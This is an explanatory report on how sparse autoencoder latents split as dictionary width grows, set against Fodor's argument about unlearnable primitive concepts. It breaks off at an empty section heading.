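# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether a neural network has a definite set of primitive concepts

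## What are a network's features, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into simpler parts. They use SAEs mostly on language models, in the hope that each part will match a concept a person can recognise. But the parts change with the size of the SAE. In a simplified version of a case from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a small SAE has one part that responds to mathematical text, while a larger SAE for the same language model instead has one part for algebra and another for topology. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it raises the question of whether the language model's basic concept was mathematics or whether algebra and topology were the basic concepts. The answer matters for the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument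 that nobody can learn a primitive concept, meaning one that isn't made up of other concepts in the same mind. Applying his argument to a network requires a way to tell which of its concepts are primitive.

### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers before it, and each position in the list is a neuron. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation vector. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, so each activation vector contained 512 numbers and can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

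The simplest way to read such a list would be to find a meaning for each neuron. This works for some neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that detect curves. But other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

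The linear representation hypothesis puts the meaning in directions instead of neurons. A feature, in this report's sense of a property that the network itself represents, has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the input:

activation vector = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the direction of the first feature and z₁ is its strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Its activation vector would contain directions for tennis, each player, championship matches, events in England and a few other features. All remaining features, such as cats and algebraic geometry, would have a strength of zero.

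Only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, has to be a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues stress that earlier layers can use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is about tennis. They also give a practical reason to expect networks to store properties along directions. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron can pick out a property stored this way in a single step. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

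Features are harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat or car" would qualify as fully as "cat" does, even though it looks like a mixture. It could be any property that people understand, but a network might discover a useful property that nobody has a word for yet. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Rejecting the first definition already requires deciding which properties are basic and which are mixtures, and the example of mathematics and algebra raises the same problem on a larger scale.

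### More features than neurons

A space of 512 dimensions can contain at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more than 512 properties. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks do this by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, imagine storing amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers, with the three directions spread as far apart as a plane allows:

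```
green (-0.5, 0.87)
          \
           \
            o-------- red (1, 0)
           /
          /
blue (-0.5, -0.87)
```

One can read a colour back by measuring how far the activation vector extends along each of the three directions. Pure red of strength 1 measures 1 along red and −0.5 along both green and blue. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions are not perpendicular. Setting negative values to zero removes the interference and makes the readout exact, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

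The scheme becomes ambiguous when all three colours can be present at once. Equal amounts of all three add up to (0, 0), the same point as no colour at all. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) are also stored as the same point, so no method of reading can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours may be present at once, every point has a single reading, but the scheme can no longer store salmon or white.

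So superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each input involves few of the available features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks whose features the researchers had put in by hand. For trained language models, this account remains a hypothesis, since nobody has an independent list of their features to count.

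### How the autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, the task is to recover feature directions from activation vectors alone. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few. An SAE learns a longer list, called its dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a rule for when it is active and a direction it adds.

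The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into one number per latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The encoder multiplies the numbers in x by the latent's own weights eᵢ, adds them up, and adds a constant cᵢ. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. If fᵢ is above zero, the latent is active. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the active latents:

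x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and b is a fixed offset that is the same for every input. Training adjusts the weights, constants, directions and offset to make the following loss small, on average, over a large stock of activation vectors (8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which is the total size of the activations multiplied by λ, a number the analyst chooses. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the directions need a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

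This loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing activation vectors accurately and sparsely. It includes no term for mathematics or any other concept, or for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept the encoder simple because stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums might extract properties that the language model's own layers cannot read, and there would be little reason to call such properties the model's features. Shi and colleagues note that this argument has not yet been tested empirically.

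A two-dimensional example of reconstruction uses the activation vector x = (2.6, 0.8), a dictionary of three latents, an offset b of zero, and a constant cᵢ of −0.1 for each latent.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Weighted sum plus constant | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 0) | (1.9, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.54, 0.72) |
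| 3 | (0, −1) | −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Latents 1 and 2 are active, and their contributions add up to (2.44, 0.72). The reconstruction is off by 0.16 in the first number and 0.08 in the second, for a squared error of 0.032. The activations sum to 2.8, so with λ = 0.3 the penalty is 0.84 and the loss is 0.872. The encoder weights of latent 1 differ from its direction because the directions of latents 1 and 2 overlap, and the weight of −0.75 subtracts what latent 2 accounts for.

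If the constants were zero instead of −0.1, the activations would be exactly 2 and 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect. The loss would still be higher, at 0.9, because the penalty would rise by more than the error would fall. An L1 penalty therefore pushes activations below the values that would best reconstruct the vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed the TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The analyst therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, rather than controlling it indirectly through λ.

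### Width and sparsity

An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a low L0 means a sparse description. In the worked example, the width is 3 and the L0 is 2, because two latents are active on the one input.

The analyst chooses the width before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It includes a series whose width doubles at each step, from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000, so that others can study the effect of width.

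Width and L0 can change largely independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same sparsity penalty for each. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, width grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The widest SAE thus describes each input with about as many latents as the narrowest, drawn from a much larger set.

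The loss does not identify a correct width, and reconstruction error alone cannot either, because it generally falls as latents are added. The number of latents is also not an estimate of how many features the network has, whether we count all of them or only those in use. For example, Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were in use.

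### From latents to features

A new latent has no label, so researchers interpret it by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, either by hand or by asking a language model to propose a description. They can also check how the latent affects the network's output. The mathematics example simplifies a real case. In the SAE of width 512, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose and that raised the probability of next words such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384 they found narrower relatives. One was active in writing about machine learning and raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Another covered both abstract algebra and topology, which the example assigns to separate latents, and raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

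Latents are part of the SAE, while features are part of the network, but much of the literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both. Leask and colleagues keep the terms separate, which is useful because a description that fits a latent well may not describe a feature. One feature might be spread over several latents, one latent might mix several features, or a latent might match no feature at all. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations, some of which measure how easily people or models can describe the latents. Being easy to describe is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the network represents.

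Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the true features if they create those features themselves. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made up four features, gave each its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, and switched them on and off independently. An SAE with four latents successfully recovered all four. But the researchers had supplied the right number of latents and used unrelated features, whereas in real data some concepts depend on others, as algebra never occurs without mathematics. For a language model, researchers have no known list of true features to check against, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also stresses. Dorrell points out that if an SAE does something odd, the cause may lie in the network or in the assumptions of the tool.

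Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". The mathematics example does not decide between these views, because enlarging the dictionary changes the set of latents but not the language model. The model may represent mathematics, or algebra and topology, or all three, and any of these is compatible with finding one latent at one dictionary width and two at another.

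## What does Fodor's argument say about primitive concepts?

Fodor divided human concepts into complex ones, which have parts, and primitive ones, which don't. HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) is complex, with HUGE, PILE and CHOCOLATE among its parts. Fodor thought nobody can learn a primitive concept, and for many years he held that nearly every concept with a one-word name is primitive. If his reasoning applies to a language model, the model could have learned MATHEMATICS only if that concept has parts.

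### The steps of the argument

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sets out the classic form of the argument in steps close to these:

1. Learning a concept C means forming and confirming a hypothesis of the form "something is a C if and only if it is an F".
2. To form that hypothesis, a learner must already have concepts that express F.
3. If C is complex, she can express F with simpler concepts.
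4. If C is primitive, she can express F only by using C itself.
5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Philosophers and linguists have failed to define almost all single-word concepts in simpler terms, which suggests that most of these concepts are primitive.
7. So people have not learned most of their single-word concepts.

Step 1 needs a defence, since people can learn a phone number without testing any hypothesis. Fodor distinguished learning a concept from merely acquiring it. A blow to the head, a pill or brain surgery might give someone a new concept, but that wouldn't count as learning. When people learn a concept, he thought, their experience gives them evidence about what it applies to, and hypothesis testing is the only process anyone has proposed that uses experience in this way. He repeated the point in a talk transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to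 Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), saying that every theory of how thought goes beyond the data is a version of hypothesis testing.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who was in the audience, suspected that this made the claim trivial. Any learning system has a range of states in which it could end up. If we call that range a "hypothesis space", then by definition every learner tests hypotheses and no learner ever reaches anything new. Fodor answered that real hypotheses have logical form, and that nobody can work out what would confirm a hypothesis without knowing its structure. His answer keeps step 1 from being trivial, but limits it to learners whose internal states have that kind of structure.

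Fodor claimed no originality for the first five steps. He said that empiricists since Locke had taken it as obvious that primitive concepts are unlearned. According to *Nativism rationalism and empiricism 1* (2014), a post on the Faculty of Language blog that sides with Fodor, empiricism's distinctive claim is that all the primitives are sensory and all other concepts are combinations of them. On this reading, empiricists and nativists agreed that people start with some primitives but disagreed about which ones.

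### A learner who has SMALL, RED and OR

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the argument with a common type of psychology experiment. A learner sees objects, hears which are "daxes", and has to work out that "dax" means "small or red". Suppose she already has the concepts SMALL, RED and OR, and at the start considers the shorter hypotheses, "small" and "red", more probable than "small or red".

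| | SMALL | RED | SMALL OR RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A small blue object is a dax | fits | does not fit | fits |
| A large red object is a dax | does not fit | fits | fits |
| A large blue object is not a dax | fits | fits | fits |
| Probability at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, by which the new probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the data if h is true:

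P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) × P(h)

She can describe all her evidence using only SMALL and RED, and she can build SMALL OR RED from concepts she already has. So step 3 seems to leave room for learning complex concepts.

Suppose instead that the learner lacks RED and that none of her other concepts separates red things from blue ones. She can still form the hypotheses SMALL and SMALL OR SMALL, but these apply to the same objects, and the large red dax refutes both. She cannot form the correct hypothesis, so no evidence can make it more probable for her. As Rule and Piantadosi put it, data can change the scores of the hypotheses but cannot add a hypothesis to the list. Fodor called this process of changing the scores belief fixation. The learner who had RED came to believe something about daxes from her evidence, but she did not get RED from it.

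If the second learner could define RED from other concepts she had, RED would be complex for her and she could build it. Whether a concept is primitive therefore depends on the mind that has it.

### Why most single-word concepts seem to have no parts

Step 6 rests on a long record of failed definitions. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, retell Fodor's attempt to define the verb "paint" while allowing himself the noun "paint". "To cover something with paint" fails because an exploding paint factory may cover bystanders with paint without painting them. Requiring an agent does not help, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their shoes has not painted the shoes. Requiring the agent to act intentionally is not enough either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on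 the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. The definition still fails if covering the surface must be the agent's main intention at that moment, because Michelangelo mainly intended to cover his brush with paint each time he dipped it, and he was not painting his brush.

Laurence and Margolis caution that "Michelangelo painted his brush" may only be an odd thing to say, in which case it is not a counterexample.

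A concept could also have parts without having a definition. According to prototype theory, the parts of a concept describe what its instances tend to be like. Fodor objected that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but we can't infer from this that a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish. Laurence and Margolis point out that Fodor gave no principled reason why definitions are the only possible structure, beyond the lack of a serious alternative.

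So step 6 is an inference from the failures so far, and many scientists reject it. The linguist Ray Jackendoff endorsed the logic of the argument "unconditionally" but thought that single-word concepts do have parts. Adults know at least 60,000 words. If nearly all the concepts those words express are primitive, and if unlearned concepts are innate, then people are born with the concepts CARBURETOR and MODEM.

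### Three versions of the argument

Fodor changed the argument over three decades, and the versions rest on different premises.

| Version | Conclusion | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Learning cannot increase a mind's expressive power | Steps 1 to 5 |
| 1981 | People learn almost no single-word concepts | Steps 1 to 6 |
| 2008 | People learn no concepts at all, even complex ones | Step 1, plus the claim that whoever can think of something as a C already has the concept C |

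The 1975 version of the argument, in *The Language of Thought*, is about expressive power, the range of contents a mind can build from its primitives. As Amini (2023) states it in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, nobody can learn a language with predicates for sets of things that their existing system of representation could not already pick out. The first learner may start using DAX as a short form of SMALL OR RED, which saves effort but picks out no new set of objects, since only a new primitive could do that. This version does not depend on how many concepts are primitive, and two different sets of primitives can give the same expressive power if each can define the members of the other.

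In 1975 Fodor left it unclear whether building a complex concept counts as learning. Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, describes him as flirting with the idea that it does, so that someone could learn BACHELOR by building it from UNMARRIED and MAN. By 1981 Fodor had decided that very few single-word concepts could be learned this way, because so few single words have definitions. With step 6, he arrived at radical concept nativism, the thesis that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are unlearned. He still allowed that people might learn complex concepts. A mind might at first use SMALL OR RED only for testing hypotheses, and make it available to memory and reasoning after confirming it. He ended the 1981 essay by saying that he was "not convinced" himself.

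In the 2005 talk, Fodor said he had come to dislike the old argument, because step 6 was its most contentious premise and he no longer needed it. He now argued from what it takes to have a concept. Having BACHELOR means being able to think about the property of being a bachelor. Anyone who tests the hypothesis that BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man is already thinking about unmarried men, and so already has BACHELOR. His 2008 book, *LOT 2*, makes the same argument with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. The argument also applies to the first learner, who gave SMALL OR RED a probability of 0.2 before she saw any objects.

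Fodor knew that this depends on a disputed view of concepts. Most psychologists, he said, identify having a concept with a skill, usually the skill of sorting things that fall under it from things that do not. He thought the skill depends on the concept instead, because people sort things by thinking about which ones fall under it. The philosopher Andy Clark replied from the audience that the argument works only for someone who denies any essential link between grasping a concept and being able to act in the world, and Fodor was happy to deny that link.

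Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer the 2008 version of Fodor's argument without relying on a different view of what having a concept involves. They imagine a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with a sequence of eight moves. She watches the others, tries to represent the sequence, notices mistakes and corrects them. She is already sure of the other moves when she spots the one she had left out, and then she represents the complete sequence for the first time. She collected all her evidence before she had the complete concept, so she did not need the concept to collect it.

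A less confident dancer might form the complete concept and then watch again to check it. She would have the concept before confirming it, but she still lacked it when she started learning, and Margolis and Laurence see no reason why a learner must acquire a concept at the same moment she finishes learning it. This seems right, and it is enough to show that complex concepts can be learned. It doesn't show that primitive concepts can be, because a learner cannot assemble them from parts.

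### Acquiring a concept without learning it

Fodor accepted that people come to have concepts they previously could not use, and in 1981 he explained this by triggering. On this account, a person's biology fixes which primitive concepts are possible and which experiences will make each one available. The experience causes the concept to become available but gives the person no evidence about it. In the 2005 talk he compared such processes to imprinting, by which a young bird becomes attached to an animal or object it meets early in life.

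If the experience only causes the concept, however, the two need not be related, and seeing a swan might trigger SATURN. Fodor therefore had to explain why people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. In 1998 he proposed that being a doorknob partly consists in having this effect on human minds. On this view, doorknobs are whatever our minds come to represent after we have met typical doorknobs. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people do not generally acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but rejects triggering for very many single-word concepts, because the experiences that lead to them are not arbitrary and the mind processes those experiences instead of merely being triggered by them. Nativists still defend triggering, for example in the chapter *Fodor and the innateness of all basic concepts* (2017).

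By then Fodor himself had moved on. He retracted radical concept nativism in a 1998 book, as Cowie (1998), in *Mad Dog Nativism*, reports, and he stopped treating "unlearned" as another word for "innate". In 2008 he described acquisition in two stages:

1. The person learns a stereotype, which is a statistical summary of what typical instances are like. For doorknobs it might include their size, shape and position on a door. This stage is ordinary inductive learning, but a stereotype is not yet a concept.
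2. A process in the brain turns the stereotype into a concept that stands for the property of being a doorknob. In the words that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *LOT 2* quotes from the book, "neurology takes over".

Fodor suggested that the second stage might work through attractors, states a system settles into once it comes near enough. A stereotype close to the DOORKNOB attractor would end up as DOORKNOB without further inference.

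Margolis and Laurence find a dilemma in the first stage. If all learning is hypothesis testing, and a learner must already have whatever her hypothesis is about, then nobody can learn a stereotype either. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, Fodor has given no reason why they cannot learn concepts that way too. The second stage also fits badly with what we know about colour. People in different cultures largely agree on the best examples of the basic colours, so their stereotypes should be much the same, but they draw the boundaries in different places. Children pick up the local boundaries as they learn the language, and it is hard to see how they could do so through a process that involves no psychology.

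### Could anyone learn a new primitive?

At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that babies start with broad concepts such as ANIMAL and only gradually divide them into narrower ones such as DOG and CAT. Her proposal looks a little like feature splitting. Fodor replied that a child must already have the concept BARK to divide animals into those that bark and those that do not.

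Mandler's account of infants also shows how a concept can be broad and acquired early without being primitive. She thought that infants build ANIMAL from an innate stock of perhaps 30 spatial primitives. To a baby, on her account, an animal is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and reacts to other things from a distance.

Laurence and Margolis offer a way to acquire a primitive concept that has no such parts, and they base it on Fodor's own theory of meaning. According to that theory, a symbol in the mind means "dog" if dogs reliably cause the mind to use it, and if anything else that causes its use, such as a cat on a dark night, does so only because dogs do. No particular belief about dogs is necessary. But something in the mind has to keep the connection between symbol and dogs in place, and Laurence and Margolis call this a sustaining mechanism. A child might build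 one as follows:

1. She sees an unfamiliar animal and sets up a new symbol for it, which as yet has no meaning.
2. She stores what such animals look and sound like, starting with their shape.
3. She assumes, as children tend to, that animals of one kind share a hidden essence. If she learns that a lifelike toy is stuffed with foam, she stops applying the symbol to it.
4. Her stored information and her assumption about essences together make the symbol respond to dogs in the way that the theory requires. The symbol now means "dog".

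If this account is correct, step 1 is false, because the child never tests a hypothesis about what the symbol means. Her beliefs about dogs are not parts of the concept either, since someone with quite different beliefs could have a symbol connected to the same animals.

Laurence and Margolis cite experiments for the tendencies in steps 2 and 3. Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a new noun for an object, and the children accepted the noun for 95% of objects with the same shape but only 60% of objects with a different shape. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that four- and five-year-olds thought a dog would be more likely to stop being a dog if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur. These experiments support the claim that children have these tendencies, but do not show that the tendencies combine to produce a concept.

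Fodor granted in 2005 that a sustaining mechanism could give someone a concept, but denied that the person would have learned it. If we were built so that learning hydrodynamics also gave us the concept DOG, we would not have learned DOG. Similarly, some ancient Greeks could think about stars because of their false theory that stars are holes in the curtain of heaven. Fodor said that a concept counts as learned only if the experience is evidence for it, and he predicted that any theory good enough to connect a symbol to tigers would already use the concept TIGER.

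Laurence replied that what a child stores about dogs is relevant to dogs in a way that hydrodynamics is not. He was willing to give up the word "learning", but held that the child would still have a new concept that was neither innate nor the result of anything like a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence later added that a few unusual cases cannot show that nobody ever learns a primitive concept, just as penguins do not show that birds cannot fly.

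Fodor's critics can give up the word "learning" and lose little, because his 1975 conclusion was about expressive power. If DOG is new and has no parts, the child can now think about a set of things that she could not pick out before, and psychology can describe how this happened. A nativist then has to deny that DOG is really new. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Georges Rey does this by distinguishing two kinds of expressive power. On his view, experience increases the range of concepts a mind can actually use, but only by triggering concepts within a range that it could express from the start. Rule and Piantadosi consider this notion of innateness empty, although they too doubt that people gain expressive power in principle, since they think humans probably already have all there is to have. Rey's distinction protects Fodor's conclusion, but it makes almost any concept a creature could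 ever acquire innate, so calling a concept innate then explains little about how minds develop.

Cain accepts that someone could learn a primitive in this way but doubts that children do. A glass of milk is a sample of a liquid with a certain chemistry and also of what mammals produce to feed their young. Those are different kinds. Cain says that if reptiles on a distant planet made a chemically identical liquid in a laboratory, it would not be milk. If a child assumes only that the stuff in front of her has some hidden essence, she has not settled which kind her symbol stands for. Likewise, a symbol that she sets up on meeting a dog might stand for domestic dogs only, or for wolves and foxes as well. To settle the matter, she would need more specific ideas about essences and evidence about which to use, and Laurence and Margolis have not shown where she gets either.

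### Three meanings of "primitive"

Rule and Piantadosi distinguish three ways in which researchers use the word "primitive", and the concept DOG shows how they come apart.

In the first sense, which is the one used so far, a primitive has no parts of its own kind. DOG is primitive in this sense if it isn't made up of other concepts in the same mind, and Fodor and his critics Laurence and Margolis all suppose that it isn't. It could still have parts of another kind, such as the activity of many neurons.

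In the second sense, a primitive is something that psychology has to take as given, even if another science can explain it. DOG is primitive in this sense on Fodor's two-stage account, because psychology explains only how we learn the stereotype, and neuroscience has to explain how we get from the stereotype to the concept. Laurence and Margolis agree with Fodor that DOG has no parts, but on their account it is not primitive in the second sense, because psychology explains how the symbol came to mean "dog".

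The third use comes from research on programs that build a library of useful routines. In this research, a primitive is any unit with its own name, including one the program assembled from simpler units while learning. Fodor, arguing with Mandler, imagined a child who defines a dog as a barking animal. If that child builds DOG from BARKING and ANIMAL, stores it under a single name and uses it to build further concepts, then DOG is primitive in the third sense but complex in the first.

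Steps 4 and 5 concern only the first sense of "primitive." People and programs often acquire new named units, and Fodor had no reason to deny this. A small SAE's single latent for mathematics is also a labeled unit, but that does not make MATHEMATICS primitive in the first sense.

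## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows, and why?

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, after comparing SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents for a one-layer transformer, which is a very small language model. They found clusters of latents that pointed in similar directions, such as several latents for Arabic script. The clusters contained more latents in larger dictionaries.

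### From one base64 latent to three

Their best-documented case is base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits that look random. At width 512, one latent was active throughout base64 strings. At width 4,096, three latents together covered about the same text, and at width 16,384 there were many more.

Two of the three were easy to describe. One was active mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. Both raised the probability of nearly the same continuations, but the digit latent raised the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues traced this difference to the fact that the language model reads text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Two neighbouring digits would have formed one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the language model predict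 even a random string.

The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that most strongly activated each latent and found readable text only in those for the third. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, but the language model treats encoded text differently from other encoded data.

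The latent for "the" in mathematical prose was one of three at width 512 that responded to technical writing. At width 16,384, the narrower latents related to it included one for machine learning, one for algebra and topology, and one for gravitation and field theory, which raised the probability of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The wider SAEs also had separate latents for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different sets of nouns. These relationships did not form a neat tree, because some latents at one width had both split and merged with others at the next.

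Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE would find if its dictionary had no size limit. Many of these features would have similar effects on the language model's output, and the model would represent them along nearby directions. A small dictionary would have too few latents for all of them, so one latent would have to cover a whole cluster of similar features and would be less specific than any of them.

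The conjecture would explain some odd latents. In small dictionaries, some latents were active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was puzzling because the language model could have handled a single token through simple statistics about what usually comes next, without using this layer. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the output. The single "P" latent looked like a blurred version of these. If the conjecture is right, choosing the correct width also matters less than one might fear, since a small dictionary summarizes the same features that a large one lists in detail.

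Conjecturing what an unlimited dictionary would contain is weaker than claiming that the language model is made of those features, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on the stronger claim. They did see one hint in its favour when they trained a second transformer from a different random start and compared each latent from the first with its closest match from the second. The median correlation between the matched latents' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

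### Splitting in a large model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the exercise on the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Some of the additional latents did not come from splits. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. So wider dictionaries add subjects as well as detail. Even the widest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

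Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

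An SAE with no latent for a concept can still capture it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. So the frequency rule describes when an SAE gives a concept its own latent, and the language model may have represented the concept even when the SAE had no latent for it.

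### Why merging two features lowers the loss

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that features split because the language model itself has the finer features. But the loss that trains the SAE would favour splitting even if the language model kept its general features separate.

Suppose a language model represents an algebra text with two features, mathematics and algebra. Each has a strength of 1, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Mathematics is the parent and algebra the child, because algebra never occurs without mathematics. An SAE can describe this text in two ways:

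| Dictionary | Activations | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for mathematics, one for algebra | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent for "mathematics and algebra" | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent points halfway between the two features, and its activation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The merged latent and the two separate latents both reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, but merging leaves one latent active instead of two. With λ = 0.3, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.42. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another latent.

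Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove a general version of this result. Let z₁ and z₂ be the strengths of the parent and the child, and let α be the share of the parent that the child's latent has taken over. When both features are present, the L1 penalty is proportional to

(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

With both strengths at 1, the penalty is 2 when α is 0, about 1.62 when α is one half, and 1.41 when α is 1. Because the penalty keeps falling as α rises, training that lowers it pushes α towards 1. For a TopK SAE, the gain comes only at the end, when the parent's latent switches off and the number of active latents drops from two to one. Jin and colleagues attribute this to measuring sparsity on each input separately. The loss doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent for mathematics in every text that involves mathematics.

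The lemma assumes that merging leaves the reconstruction as good as before. That requires the parent and child to keep a fixed ratio, because a merged latent always adds them in the same proportion. When Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, let the parent's strength vary in an artificial dataset, the parent's latent stayed on as a small correction, with an activation of about 0.2 where it would otherwise have been 1. The pressure to merge remained, but the merge was incomplete.

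Whether the general latent survives depends on whether its feature ever occurs alone. If every mathematical text were about either algebra or topology, two merged latents would cover them all, and a separate latent for mathematics would never need to be active. The general latent would disappear, leaving two latents at the larger width where there was one at the smaller. If some mathematical texts belonged to neither field, the SAE would keep a latent for mathematics, but it would not activate on algebra or topology, which is called feature absorption.

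The loss also does not penalize the number of latents in the dictionary, which helps explain why width matters. An extra latent can reduce the loss either by covering a feature that the dictionary lacks or by merging two that it already has. Covering a new feature removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.3, so it reduces the loss by 0.70 each time the feature occurs. Merging two features reduces the loss by 0.18 each time the pair occurs. (Both figures ignore the slight shrinking of activations under an L1 penalty.) A merged latent therefore reduces the loss more than a latent for a new feature if the pair occurs at least four times as often. This could be why a dictionary with eleven latents for San Francisco had none for many London boroughs.

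### The latent that missed the word "short"

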